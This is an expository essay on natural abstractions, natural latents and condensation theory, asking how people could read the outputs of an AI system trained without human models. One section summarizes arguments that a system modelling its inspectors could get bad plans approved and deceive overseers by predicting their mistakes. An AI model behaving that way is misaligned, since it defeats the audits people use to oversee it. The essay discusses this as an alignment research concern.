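# Natural abstractions as a route to shared concepts without modeling people

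## Unreadable outputs and the hypothesis offered as an answer

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself favors certain ways of summarizing things, such as the concepts "tree" and "temperature", so learners as different as people and computer programs arrive at much the same ones. The researcher John Wentworth developed the idea as part of his work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. It also bears on the narrower practical problem of how people could understand the results of a machine that has no information about people.

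Suppose an AI system learns chemistry only from measurements, such as reaction yields, spectra and boiling points. Its developers exclude textbooks, journal articles and everything else people wrote for one another from its training data. Chemists ask it for a catalyst that will make a certain reaction run at room temperature. It returns a compound, a recipe for making it, and the basis for its choice, which consists of four thousand numbers. The chemists make the compound and the reaction runs. But nobody can tell from the numbers why it runs, so nobody can say whether a cheaper metal would also work or what will happen in a factory where the mixture gets hotter.

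The chemists can check the output, but it isn't readable, because a competent person can't understand and use it. Checking shows whether this compound works under the conditions they tried, but it doesn't help them design the next one.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large arrays of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time so that the outputs do better by some measure, which here is the match between predicted and measured yields. The trained network internally encodes each compound it receives as a list of numbers, called its representation of the compound. The four thousand numbers are such a list, and nobody chose what each one stands for.

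A chemist would describe the same compound with concepts, such as "acid" or "ring of six carbon atoms." A concept here is a way of treating many things as alike, so that what we learn about a few of them applies to the rest. Someone who knows that a liquid is a strong acid knows roughly what it will do to limestone, even if they have never seen that liquid before.

Concepts depend on abstraction, which means describing a thing by a short summary and dropping the rest. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of work on the hypothesis, illustrates this with a computer. At the lowest level, a running program is many electrons moving through chips. An engineer can ignore the electrons, track the voltages at certain points, and predict what the computer will do almost as well. She can then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an idealized logic circuit. An abstraction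 is a function *f* that takes the detailed state *X* of a system and returns a summary *f*(*X*). Most such functions are useless. For example, recording the position of every thousandth electron would greatly shorten the description, but it would lose the program and keep detail that no one needs.

### Why anyone would keep people out

The chemists' trouble might go away if the developers let the system read what chemists write. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Kumar was also at DeepMind), gave reasons for caution about this. They worry about human models, meaning any part of an AI system that represents how people think, behave or judge. Developers may build one deliberately, for instance by training a system to predict which answers people will approve. One may also form unintentionally when a system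 learns from text or video that people made.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is about audits. In their example, engineers ask a very capable AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. They test it first on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and each time they get sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should now trust it with the real city depends on whether it has a human model. The engineers can only test the plans by their own judgment. If the system has no information about that judgment, a plan that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good plan. If it has a model of what they approve of, the plan may look good because of that model.

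Suppose, for example, that half of a system's plans are good, and that inspectors approve 90 percent of the good plans and 10 percent of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good 90 percent of the time. If the system gains an accurate model of the inspectors and can get 80 percent of its bad plans approved, an approved plan is good only 53 percent of the time, even though the inspectors are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies old exams instead of the material, so that the higher the score, the less it shows about what the student knows.

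Leaving out the human model weakens this problem but doesn't remove it. When engineers repeatedly reject flawed plans and repair the system, they select for systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure much weaker than the pressure on a system with a human model, because it acts only when people intervene rather than throughout training.

Kumar and Garrabrant add several risks. A programming error does more harm in a system that contains detailed information about human preferences. In their toy example, the error flips the sign of the objective, and the system pursues the opposite of what people want. A system with a good psychological model can also deceive the people in charge more easily, because it can predict which mistakes they are likely to make. And if a system accurately encodes what people value, other parties can make threats against those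 values. Two more risks, that the model of a person might be able to suffer and that it might start acting as an agent in its own right, rest on the more speculative idea that modeling people well comes close to simulating them. They think that human models raise the chance of such stray agents only a little. The audit argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on any of these claims.

Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledge the drawbacks of avoiding human models. People usually tell a machine what they want through human judgments, and without those someone has to specify the task completely, which is notoriously hard. Some tasks may also go better with a model of human thinking. And information about people leaks in. A transit network is designed for passengers, even an abstract puzzle carries traces of its designer, and a table of known drugs is also a record of human illnesses.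 A restricted system, meaning one that its developers train for a single subject and keep from information about people, is therefore restricted only to a degree. The degree still matters, because Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system that learns in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to form a human model than one that learns from human text and video.

### The reply from oversight

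The main objection to banning human models is that a ban rules out human feedback on an AI system's reasoning, which is one of the best tools for keeping the system safe. People can supervise a system by its results or by its reasoning. Checking results in chemistry takes little human judgment, because an instrument measures the yield. But to give feedback on reasoning, someone has to mark the steps as sound or unsound, and a system trained on thousands of these marks learns a good deal about how people judge. Without this feedback, the system must find its own way of reasoning by trial and error. That reasoning may be hard for anyone to follow, and it may serve an aim that nobody intended.

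How serious this drawback is depends on the task. Sales and marketing already give the system a lot of information about people, so feedback on its reasoning adds little. In physics or chemistry, that feedback could easily be its largest source of information about people.

Defenders of restriction answer that a rule against any modeling of people would be easier to oversee. Telling whether a system is processing facts about molecules or facts about people looks feasible, at least with better tools for inspecting networks. It looks far harder to tell whether a system that constantly models people is doing so to help them or to manipulate them. But the protection weakens as systems grow more capable. A system that pursued its own goals and needed resources for them would have reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and it might do so quickly.

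So the two approaches carry different risks, and nobody has a common scale for comparing them. Restriction looks most attractive for a capable but bounded system working on a subject like chemistry, but that is also where it most clearly makes outputs harder to read.

Whether "the metal donates electrons to the ring" explains anything depends on what the listener already understands, so a system would seem to need a model of the listener to explain its results well. The obvious training methods supply one. Developers can train the system on explanations that people have written, or they can have people rate its explanations and train it toward high ratings. Ratings bring back the audit problem in a worse form, because a system that learns to produce explanations people find clear has learned what convinces them, and a clear explanation can be false. Developers appear to have to choose between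 results they cannot read and a system trained to sound right.

### What the hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis suggests a way to avoid that choice. If the system already shares the chemists' concepts because both learned them from chemistry, nobody has to teach the system about chemists.

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries. The third, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and speech.

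In a set of slides, Wentworth describes everyday abstraction as summarizing whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant far away from it. The distance can be in space or time. Chan, Lang and Jenner reason that things affect one another locally, so an influence has to pass through many intermediate layers to reach anywhere distant. Each layer adds noise, and in chaotic systems small errors grow quickly, so most of the information is lost and only what passes through almost intact arrives. The standard example is gas in a sealed box. Collisions soon scramble every molecule's exact position and speed, while the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed, and physicists use those few quantities to describe the gas.

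The argument for convergence builds on this. A mouse fleeing a cat benefits from tracking the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because those movements never affect the mouse in a way it could predict. The same goes for a dog chasing the cat, or for a person trying to get it into a carrier. Since little information survives the distance, learners who have to predict things at a distance have little to choose from. The weak point is that learners can differ in what counts as distant, and the hairs matter a great deal to a flea.

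Chan, Lang and Jenner break convergence into finer claims, which a rotating gear can illustrate. A 100-gram steel gear contains about 10²⁴ atoms. To predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, an engineer needs the gear's angle and how fast it turns. For other purposes, she may want its mass or temperature.

Part of the hypothesis is that most learners use subsets of the same abstractions. One system may track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but none tracks the jiggling of one particular atom. A learner that lacks some concept is therefore not a counterexample, so it is not obvious what would refute the hypothesis. Which learners the claim covers is also unsettled. At the time of the review, Wentworth's working guess was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which is broad enough to include both brains and neural networks.

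Another claim is that the set of abstractions is roughly discrete, with gaps between its members. Without gaps, a system could track a blend of speed and temperature, *a* times the speed plus *b* times the temperature, instead of either quantity, and varying *a* and *b* would give endless blends, each slightly different from the next. Suppose one gear turns at 10 radians per second at 300 kelvin, and another turns at 5 radians per second at 400 kelvin. Twice the speed plus a tenth of the temperature is 50 for both, so an engineer who receives only that number cannot tell the gears apart. A second blend, the speed plus a tenth of the temperature, is 40 for the first gear and 45 for the second. With both blends, she could recover speed and temperature by subtraction if she knew the *a* and *b* used in each. Otherwise she could not read the two numbers, even though together they contain all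 the information in speed and temperature.

Discreteness therefore matters more for readable outputs than it might seem, but the physical argument supports it less than any other claim. Speed is a good candidate for a natural abstraction because it is redundant, meaning that it can be worked out from any small patch of the gear, using the average motion of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. The theory of natural latents turns this redundancy into a formal condition. But as Chan, Lang and Jenner point out, blends of speed and temperature are just as redundant, so redundancy doesn't explain why learners would settle on the two separate quantities. The reviewers allow that learners with different needs may draw a concept slightly differently. The discreteness claim is that these differences are too small for neighboring concepts to run together.

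Another claim is that general-purpose learners can acquire any natural abstraction. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but picks it up from a few examples after the first snowfall. If this holds broadly, a capable machine's concepts would at worst be unfamiliar to people, who could then learn them. The reviewers again caution that a much larger system may track things in more detail than a human mind can handle.

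The more recent *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (May 2026) accepts much of the convergence but disputes the reason for it. It compares concepts to body shapes in evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike, although their ancestors did not, because both had to swim fast. The likeness also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which lack one, hunt in the same sea with an entirely different shape. On this account, learners converge when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, and the agreement can break when the learner's design or training changes. The post lists what learners may share: the laws of physics, a scale of roughly a meter, a second and a kilogram, the same senses, and a world full of human language.

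That list raises a concern about restricted systems. The chemistry system shares physics with the chemists, but its developers have deliberately removed human language, its data come from instruments rather than eyes, and its subject is a ten-billionth of a meter across. If Wentworth's form of the hypothesis is right, most of these differences should do no harm. But if agreement depends on shared surroundings, the restriction removes part of what produces it.

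### From the hypothesis to a readable output

The argument that a restricted system could produce readable outputs runs through five steps.

1. The subject has natural concepts, compact summaries that carry most of what matters for prediction in it.
2. The restricted system comes to use those concepts during training.
3. People have these concepts already, or can learn them.
4. The system states its output in these concepts.
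5. Someone, or some procedure, matches each concept to a word or an explanation without relying on a human model.

This requires less than the full hypothesis in that the system and people must share concepts about chemistry, but not about fairness or friendship, where human concepts probably owe a good deal to instinct and culture. It is more demanding in another way. A system that learns from captions and articles must predict human words, which gives it a strong incentive to pick up human concepts. A restricted system lacks that incentive, so any concepts it shares with people must come from the subject matter.

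Each step can fail even if the others hold. If every step had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole route would have about a one-in-three chance of working.

A subject may have no compact summaries. The yield of some reaction might depend on several hundred small influences of about equal weight, with no shorter description that predicts nearly as well. A subject may also support more than one good set of concepts. Chemists describe the same bonds with valence bond theory, which places electron pairs between particular atoms, and with molecular orbital theory, which spreads electrons over the whole molecule. They use both because each is more convenient for certain questions. A system that used a third set of concepts would not be making a mistake.

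A system may also miss natural concepts that exist. Training rewards only accurate predictions, and a network can sometimes make them by memorizing examples or relying on an accident of the data, such as one laboratory having measured all the best catalysts. Chan, Lang and Jenner write in their review that the evidence is mixed on whether separately trained networks learn the same things.

There is better evidence that people can learn the concepts. Some ancient cultures had no number zero, but people today can learn it. Zero is a simple idea, though. A summary consisting of ten thousand numbers could be far smaller than the system it describes, and natural in every sense Wentworth intends, yet be too large for anyone to hold in mind.

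Even if a system learns concepts that people share, its output may not express them. The chemistry system's developers trained it to output recipes, and nothing in that training ties the form of the output to the system's internal concepts. A chess program might represent king safety well but display only a move. Either the developers design an output that exposes the internal concepts, or someone has to look for them inside the network.

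The last step is the one most likely to reintroduce a model of humans. A concept inside a network has no label, and a system that has never met human language cannot supply one. It could instead present compounds that fall under the concept and compounds that do not, and leave the naming to the chemists. This would be practical if the concepts were discrete. If there are a thousand candidate concepts and each example rules out half of those remaining, ten examples are enough. If the concepts blend into one another continuously, no number of examples singles out exactly one.

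If every compound on the list is both an acid and colorless, the chemists cannot tell which property the system is pointing to. The system can solve this by including acids of different colors, which requires information only about compounds. But a chemist may also fix on a property that the list rules out only weakly, such as an unusual smell, because a teacher once emphasized it. The system would need information about the chemist to anticipate that.

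## Theorems on when two learners must share a concept

Wentworth's physical argument makes it plausible that little information travels far, but it leaves open whether two learners who keep that information would store it in the same form. Two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a point that Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularizing. They ask when one learner can be sure that its concept is a function of another learner's concept, whatever the other learner's model looks like inside. They show that this is guaranteed for concepts that meet two conditions, mediation and redundancy, and for no others.

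### Entropy and independence

Both conditions concern uncertainty, which information theory measures in bits. If a quantity *X* takes the value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A toss that comes up heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. A quantity whose value everyone already knows has an entropy of zero.

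The conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after learning *X*. If it is zero, *X* determines *Y*. If it is small, *X* nearly determines *Y*, because the best guess at *Y* from *X* is wrong with probability at most *H*(*Y* | *X*)/2, with entropy measured in bits. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*) is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

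Two quantities can depend on each other and yet become independent once a third is known. If two imprecise thermometers hang in the same room and one reads high, the other probably does too, because the room is probably warm. But someone who knows the room's temperature learns nothing more about one reading from the other. The readings are conditionally independent given the temperature.

### Mediation and redundancy

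Wentworth and Lorell imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. The models assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as a chemist's measurements of two samples of one solution. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity that explains the observations but isn't observed directly. Alice's latent variable and Bob's can be entirely different.

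A latent variable Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = *P*(*x*₁ | λ) · *P*(*x*₂ | λ) for every value λ.

In terms of information, *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ) = 0. Any information that the two samples share has to pass through Λ.

A latent variable is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. In terms of entropy, *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0.

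Each condition is easy to satisfy without the other. The complete record of the first sample mediates, because someone who has it learns nothing more about that sample from the second. But it isn't redundant, because nobody can reconstruct every detail of the first sample from the second. A constant, such as the number 7, is redundant because anyone can state it without looking at either sample, but it mediates only if the samples are independent.

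A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it holds everything the two observables have in common and nothing else. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, molecular motions in one chunk carry almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

### Why a natural latent always translates

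The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. Let Λ be a mediator and *R* a redundant variable. Given any value λ of the mediator, the two observables are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are also independent. But both equal *R*, so they always equal each other, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. For example, if *R* were a yes-or-no variable that came out "yes" 70 percent of the time given λ, two independent copies would disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). So *R* has just one value for each λ, which means that Λ determines *R*.

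The argument also holds approximately when its two conditions fail slightly. Suppose the mediator leaves ε₁ bits of mutual information between the observables, and each observable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about *R*. Then the mediator leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about *R*.

If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's is any mediator, then Bob's determines Alice's, because Alice's is redundant. Alice's variable can therefore be translated into Bob's model. For this, Alice only needs to know that Bob's model makes the same predictions as hers and that its latent variable fully explains the dependence between the observables.

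The converse depends on which mediators Bob may choose. Suppose Alice's latent variable mediates, and she wants it to be a function of Bob's latent variable for any mediator he picks. Bob may pick *X*₁ itself, since *X*₁ always mediates between itself and *X*₂. Alice's latent variable must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also pick *X*₂, so it must be a function of *X*₂ as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition. A learner who wants this guarantee for every possible partner therefore has to use a natural latent.

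A reader pointed out in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* that Alice's variable has to be a mediator from the start. Otherwise she could use a constant, which every latent variable determines, and her guarantee would be trivial. If Alice's and Bob's latent variables are both natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information.

### A coin and two unreliable bits

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two medians because the flips are independent once the bias is known.

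The majority side is nearly redundant. If the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, both batches will almost certainly show more heads. If it lands heads 51 percent of the time, a batch of 1,000 has roughly a one-in-four chance of showing more tails, and the batches often disagree. Such nearly fair coins are rare under Carol's assumptions. Averaged over all biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. The theorem then bounds the uncertainty that remains once Carol knows the bias at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The bound can be halved, because the first batch determines its own majority exactly and only the second batch contributes an error.

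The majority side isn't a natural latent, though. Two batches from the same coin share nearly 4 bits of information, since if one has 900 heads, the other probably has about 900 too. The majority side accounts for less than 1 of those bits. Someone who knows only that both batches were mostly heads has learned little about whether the coin is slightly or heavily biased. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, since either batch gives a good estimate of it.

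Other pairs of observables have no natural latent. One example is two bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree 90 percent of the time. An exact natural latent would have to satisfy *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) with certainty. But all four combinations of the bits occur, so *f*₁(0) must equal both *f*₂(0) and *f*₂(1), and so must *f*₁(1). All four values are then the same, and the latent is a constant. A constant can't mediate between the bits, because they depend on each other.

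Approximate candidates don't do well either. The table gives the errors, in bits, for the two obvious candidates and a less obvious one, in which a hidden bit produces both visible bits and each visible bit differs from it about 5 percent of the time.

| Latent variable | Dependence left between the bits | Uncertainty left by the first bit | Uncertainty left by the second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
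| The first bit | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| A hidden common cause | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

All of these errors are large compared with the 1 bit in each observable. One learner could use the first bit as its latent variable, another could use the second bit, and a third could use the hidden cause. All three would make identical predictions and have a complete explanation, but none could reliably recover another's latent variable. The environment doesn't determine which of the three models a learner will use.

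According to Wentworth and Lorell, an exact natural latent exists if and only if some quantity takes the same value in both observables with certainty and the observables are independent once that value is known. Few real systems strictly meet these conditions. Gases and long runs of coin flips come close because each observable averages over many small parts, so two independent estimates of the same quantity nearly always agree.

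### Reading a machine's concept

Suppose the chemistry system plays Alice and a chemist plays Bob. For two samples of a solution, the system's latent variable is some number and the chemist's is the solution's acidity. If the system's number is natural and acidity is a mediator, acidity determines the system's number. The chemist can then learn how the two correspond by preparing twenty solutions of known acidity, recording the system's number for each and drawing a curve through the points. This requires no information about how chemists think, so she can take the last step of the route, matching concepts to words, without a human model.

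The guarantee is that the chemist's concept determines the system's. To read the output, she needs to go from the system's concept to hers, and the guarantee is weaker in that direction because her latent variable may contain more than the system's. If her account of a solution includes its acidity and the technician who mixed it, the system's number can determine the acidity but not the technician. That does no harm here, but in general one value of the system's concept could correspond to many values of hers. The two concepts match one to one only when hers is natural too.

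Her concept also has to mediate, meaning that it must fully explain why two samples resemble each other. Sorting solutions only into "sour" and "not sour" doesn't do this, because two sour samples will still tend to be sour to a similar degree. The theorem therefore gives someone who sorts this way no guarantee about the system's number. This is a serious restriction, because people are most likely to consult a machine about subjects they can't fully explain themselves.

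The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the output will be readable. Two natural latents carry the same information, but one may scramble it, as two blends of the steel gear's speed and temperature do. A concept spread over four thousand numbers might be equivalent to "acidity 2, charge +1" and still be hard to recognize. A readable output seems to need to be discrete, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

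### Where the premises fail

The theorem assumes that both learners assign the same probabilities to the observables, but a system worth consulting often predicts better than the people consulting it. Suppose chemists run the same reaction in two flasks and believe that the yields are independent once they know the temperature. The system has learned that traces of palladium in a shared bottle of solvent raise both yields. Its latent variable includes the palladium level, which it can estimate from either flask. The chemists' latent variable, temperature, doesn't determine the palladium level. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two models assign different probabilities to the yields. The system's concept is useful to the chemists because it accounts for a correlation that their model misses.

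*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives an example of two learners whose predictions are close by one measure but whose concepts are very different. A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice thinks it works perfectly, except for a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ that it is broken and puts out unrelated noise. Bob thinks it is broken, except for a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ that it works. Each model has an excellent natural latent, with errors of about a billionth of a bit. Alice's is the whole million-bit message, which input and output share. Bob's is empty, since input and output share nothing. The post measures the distance between the models by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence that one observation gives for one model over the other, and this is only about 50 bits, although the latents differ by a million bits.

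How much this matters depends on whether 50 bits counts as close. Commenters on the post objected that Alice and Bob hold radically different beliefs, and that learners with broadly similar experience may never differ in this way. The objection has some force, because if Alice and Bob watch a single message go through, one of them will almost certainly change their mind. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls the problem the main remaining loophole and notes that two learners could in principle settle such differences by experiment. The chemists could do this, since they have a laboratory. But they would have to learn to predict as well as the system before the guarantee applied, and they had hoped that a readable output would help them do that.

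There is also a partial mathematical repair, in which each learner builds its latent variable by a fixed recipe that redraws each observable at random given the others. In the channel example, the resulting latent variables still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent variable would imply about the observables. The general bound for this recipe grows with the number of observables, and *Tiny Mixtures* rates it as mediocre. In the online discussion of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell accept that the main theorem isn't robust on this premise, and they point to a version based on the lengths of computer programs that does better.

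The learners must also divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume only that the two can agree on some division, but the division they choose can determine whether a latent is natural. A single roll of a die of unknown bias gives very little information about the bias, so the bias isn't redundant over individual rolls. But if 1,000 rolls are split into two batches of 500, each batch gives a good estimate, so the bias is approximately natural over the batches. Similarly, a learner that processes a spectrum as a thousand separate channels and a chemist who sees five peaks may find different natural latents, or one may find none. Learners with other senses or needs might divide things differently still, and arguments that concepts depend on the observer start from this possibility.

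Even when both premises hold, the translation may be too hard to compute. For example, two observables might each contain a copy of the same very large number, the product of two primes. A chemist's latent variable is the product, and the system's is the pair of primes. Both are exactly natural, and each determines the other. The product can be computed from the primes with one multiplication, but recovering the primes from the product would take more computing than anyone has, if the primes are large enough. Entropy measures what a variable determines, regardless of how much work it takes to calculate. Few concepts in chemistry are this hard to translate, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a simple translation, or one that a chemist could work out from twenty examples.

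### Whether learners use natural latents at all

The translation theorem compares concepts that learners already have. It doesn't address whether training produces natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal arguments on that question. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. A system that must predict one observable from another through a narrow channel would tend to keep only the natural latent. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other one. A system that must work when some of its inputs are missing would tend to keep information it can recover from any of them.

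These arguments are reasonable, but they apply only as far as the pressures do. A network with plenty of spare capacity can store the whole first observable, as lazy Bob did, and predict just as well as one that finds the smallest mediator. It may also contain a natural latent but produce its outputs without using it.

Theorems about training itself exist for simple cases. Ziyin and Chuang show that, in a class of deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, two networks with different widths and depths end up with the same representation up to a rotation, even when trained on different data by the usual method of small random corrections. Most solutions that fit the data equally well don't have this property, but training leads to the ones that do. Ziyin and Chuang also list at least six ways the result can fail, and practical networks aren't linear.

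*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that a learner can recover hidden concepts by comparing several sufficiently different classes of observations, without assuming what kind of concepts they are. For a chemistry system, this suggests training on varied families of compounds, since comparison can't reveal a concept that never changes across the data. The proof assumes that true concepts generated the data, which is part of what the natural abstraction hypothesis is meant to establish.

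### Earlier theorems

Natural latents replaced an earlier line of work that included Wentworth's 2021 telephone theorem, named after the children's game. The theorem applies to a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Information about the first variable cannot increase along the chain, so it must eventually level off. In the limit, the information that survives is carried by a quantity that passes from link to link unchanged, like the energy of a sealed gas. But the theorem doesn't show how much other information remains after, for example, fifty links, and it describes a physical chain rather than two learners' models of it.

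Wentworth then defined abstractions as redundant information, meaning the information that survives if someone repeatedly redraws each part of a system at random given all the others. He tried to prove that, once this information is known, the system follows a maximum-entropy distribution, which is the most random distribution consistent with certain known averages. Physicists describe a gas this way when they know its average energy. The result would have given natural abstractions a specific mathematical form that researchers could look for inside a network, but the proof failed.

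In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner criticized the theory for leaving its central claims about convergence unproven. Wentworth responded largely with new theorems. The translation theorem compares two learners directly, needs only two observables instead of an endless chain, gives explicit error bounds, and drops the claim about maximum entropy. One part of the criticism still applies, because no theorem shows that ordinary training arrives at natural latents.

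### The 2026 theorem on looser redundancy

A concept fails the redundancy condition if it combines the temperature of a gas with random noise of the learner's own, because no chunk of gas determines the noise. Wentworth and Lorell had therefore long worked with a looser condition, under which one observable adds no information about the latent variable once the other is known. They call a latent variable that mediates and satisfies the looser condition a stochastic natural latent. It can carry any amount of irrelevant noise, so the clean translation guarantee does not hold.

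The noise is easy to remove in the exact case, but the approximate case turned out to be hard. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a strict one exists with at most about nine times the error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof that nobody could repair. A year later, Lorell (2026) announced a new proof in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, which he had worked out over about a month with the help of language models. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, accepted it. One reader, who had independently written out the conjecture in Lean, confirmed that the proof covered his version too.

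The theorem applies to any two observables with finitely many values. Add up the three errors of a stochastic natural latent Λ: the dependence it leaves between the observables, and what each observable adds about Λ once the other is known. Then there is a function Γ of the observables with

*H*(Γ | *X*₁) + *H*(Γ | *X*₂) + *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Γ) ≤ *C* × (the three errors of Λ).

The same constant *C* works for every pair. Lorell's first proof gave 1,771, and others lowered it to 698 and then 96 in the discussion of his post. He expects the true value to be near 2, and a reader reported a proof that it is at least 1.948. If the errors of Λ sum to a thousandth of a bit, the theorem with *C* = 1,771 guarantees only that some strict latent variable has errors below 1.8 bits, which is useless for small systems. With *C* = 96, the bound is about 0.1 bits.

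The two bits that agree 90 percent of the time show why the theorem adds the errors together. A commenter posted a counterexample, worked out by the language model Claude Opus 5, to a version that would hold mediation fixed and bound the redundancy error alone. In it, a stochastic latent reveals the first bit one time in ten and is otherwise blank. This latent mediates slightly better than a constant does, and its redundancy error under the looser condition is only 0.047 bits. Any strict latent that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, ten times as much. If the latent reveals the bit one time in a hundred, the ratio is a hundred, so no constant factor would cover every case.

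For readable outputs, the theorem widens the range of machine concepts that can be translated. If the system's concept is noisy but nearly natural in the looser sense, a clean concept exists nearby, and any chemist with a mediator can nearly determine it. But the proof doesn't give a practical way to construct the clean concept. The theorem also applies to a single probability distribution, so the chemist and the system must still make the same predictions.

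### Condensation

A natural latent is a single block of information, so it can't separate speed from temperature. In 2025 Sam Eisenstat published a theory called condensation that divides the block into pieces. Demski's 2025 review, also titled *Condensation*, compares it to an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerks keep answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. For every visitor, a clerk fetches all the notebooks tagged with any of the questions asked. The aim is for the clerks to fetch as little text as possible.

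Suppose that questions about fluids and questions about animal populations each need 10 pages of their own, and that both need the same 5 pages on differential equations. If the desk keeps everything in one notebook, a clerk fetches 25 pages for every visitor. If it has a notebook for each topic and copies the 5 pages into both, the clerk fetches 30 pages for a visitor with both questions. If it puts the 5 pages in a third notebook tagged for both topics, the clerk fetches 15 pages for one question and 25 for both. No arrangement requires fewer pages for any visitor, and the shared notebook corresponds to a concept.

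In the mathematical version, the questions become observables, the notebooks become latent variables, and entropy replaces the page count. A clerk can use a notebook with more tags to interpret one with fewer, so each notebook contributes to the total only the entropy it adds to those above it. The total a clerk fetches for a set of questions can't be smaller than the entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every possible set of questions, Eisenstat calls the arrangement a perfect condensation.

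He proves that any two perfect condensations of the same observables match piece by piece. A latent variable in one condensation, bundled with all those that contribute to at least the same observables, determines the corresponding bundle in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the agreement of two exact natural latents is a special case. They construct a condensation with a single shared notebook from a natural latent, at most doubling the error.

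Condensation can separate the gear's speed from its temperature. Suppose the two vary independently, the speed also shows up in the motion of the next gear, and the temperature also shows up in the casing. Speed and temperature then carry different sets of tags, so a perfect condensation keeps them apart. A blend would make a clerk fetch information about temperature to answer a question about the next gear. Discreteness follows from which parts of the world each quantity affects. If two quantities affect exactly the same observables, condensation puts them into one notebook and the problem of blends returns.

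Gillen and Chiang's example is a set of 36 points in the plane, which form four clusters in two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones predicts well but scores badly, because answering a question about one late point requires nearly all the earlier points. A model scores much better if it has one latent variable for each cluster's center, one for each group's center and one for the shape that all the clusters share, because a single point already gives a fair estimate of where its cluster lies.

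Perfect condensation requires every shared latent variable to be recoverable from any one of the observables it contributes to. The two unreliable bits don't allow this either. Each has 1 bit of entropy and together they have 1.47, so the shared variable would need 0.53 bits of entropy and be recoverable from either bit alone. No such variable exists, because only a constant can be determined with certainty from each of them. Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, and bounds how much two of them can differ based on how far each is from perfect.

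Demski also objects that the theory counts the effort of fetching information but not of using it, so the difficulty with the primes remains. He finds it artificial that clerks always fetch by tags, and he warns that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. Like the translation theorem, condensation assumes that two learners begin with the same variables. *Condensation and Relevance* gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example of variables on which they might agree. Chemistry fits this assumption better than most subjects, since the system and the chemists can use the same spectra and yields, but they would still need to assign the same probabilities to these data.

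Some of Eisenstat's newer results don't require a perfect match. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines an almost perfect condensation, in which each latent variable can be recovered from any large enough group of the observables it affects. If the latent variables also affect sufficiently different groups of observables, the two learners' concepts pair off one to one. Without that condition, each concept of one learner is determined by a small number of the other's. Eisenstat gives these results informally, without proofs, and says he would like less artificial examples of them.

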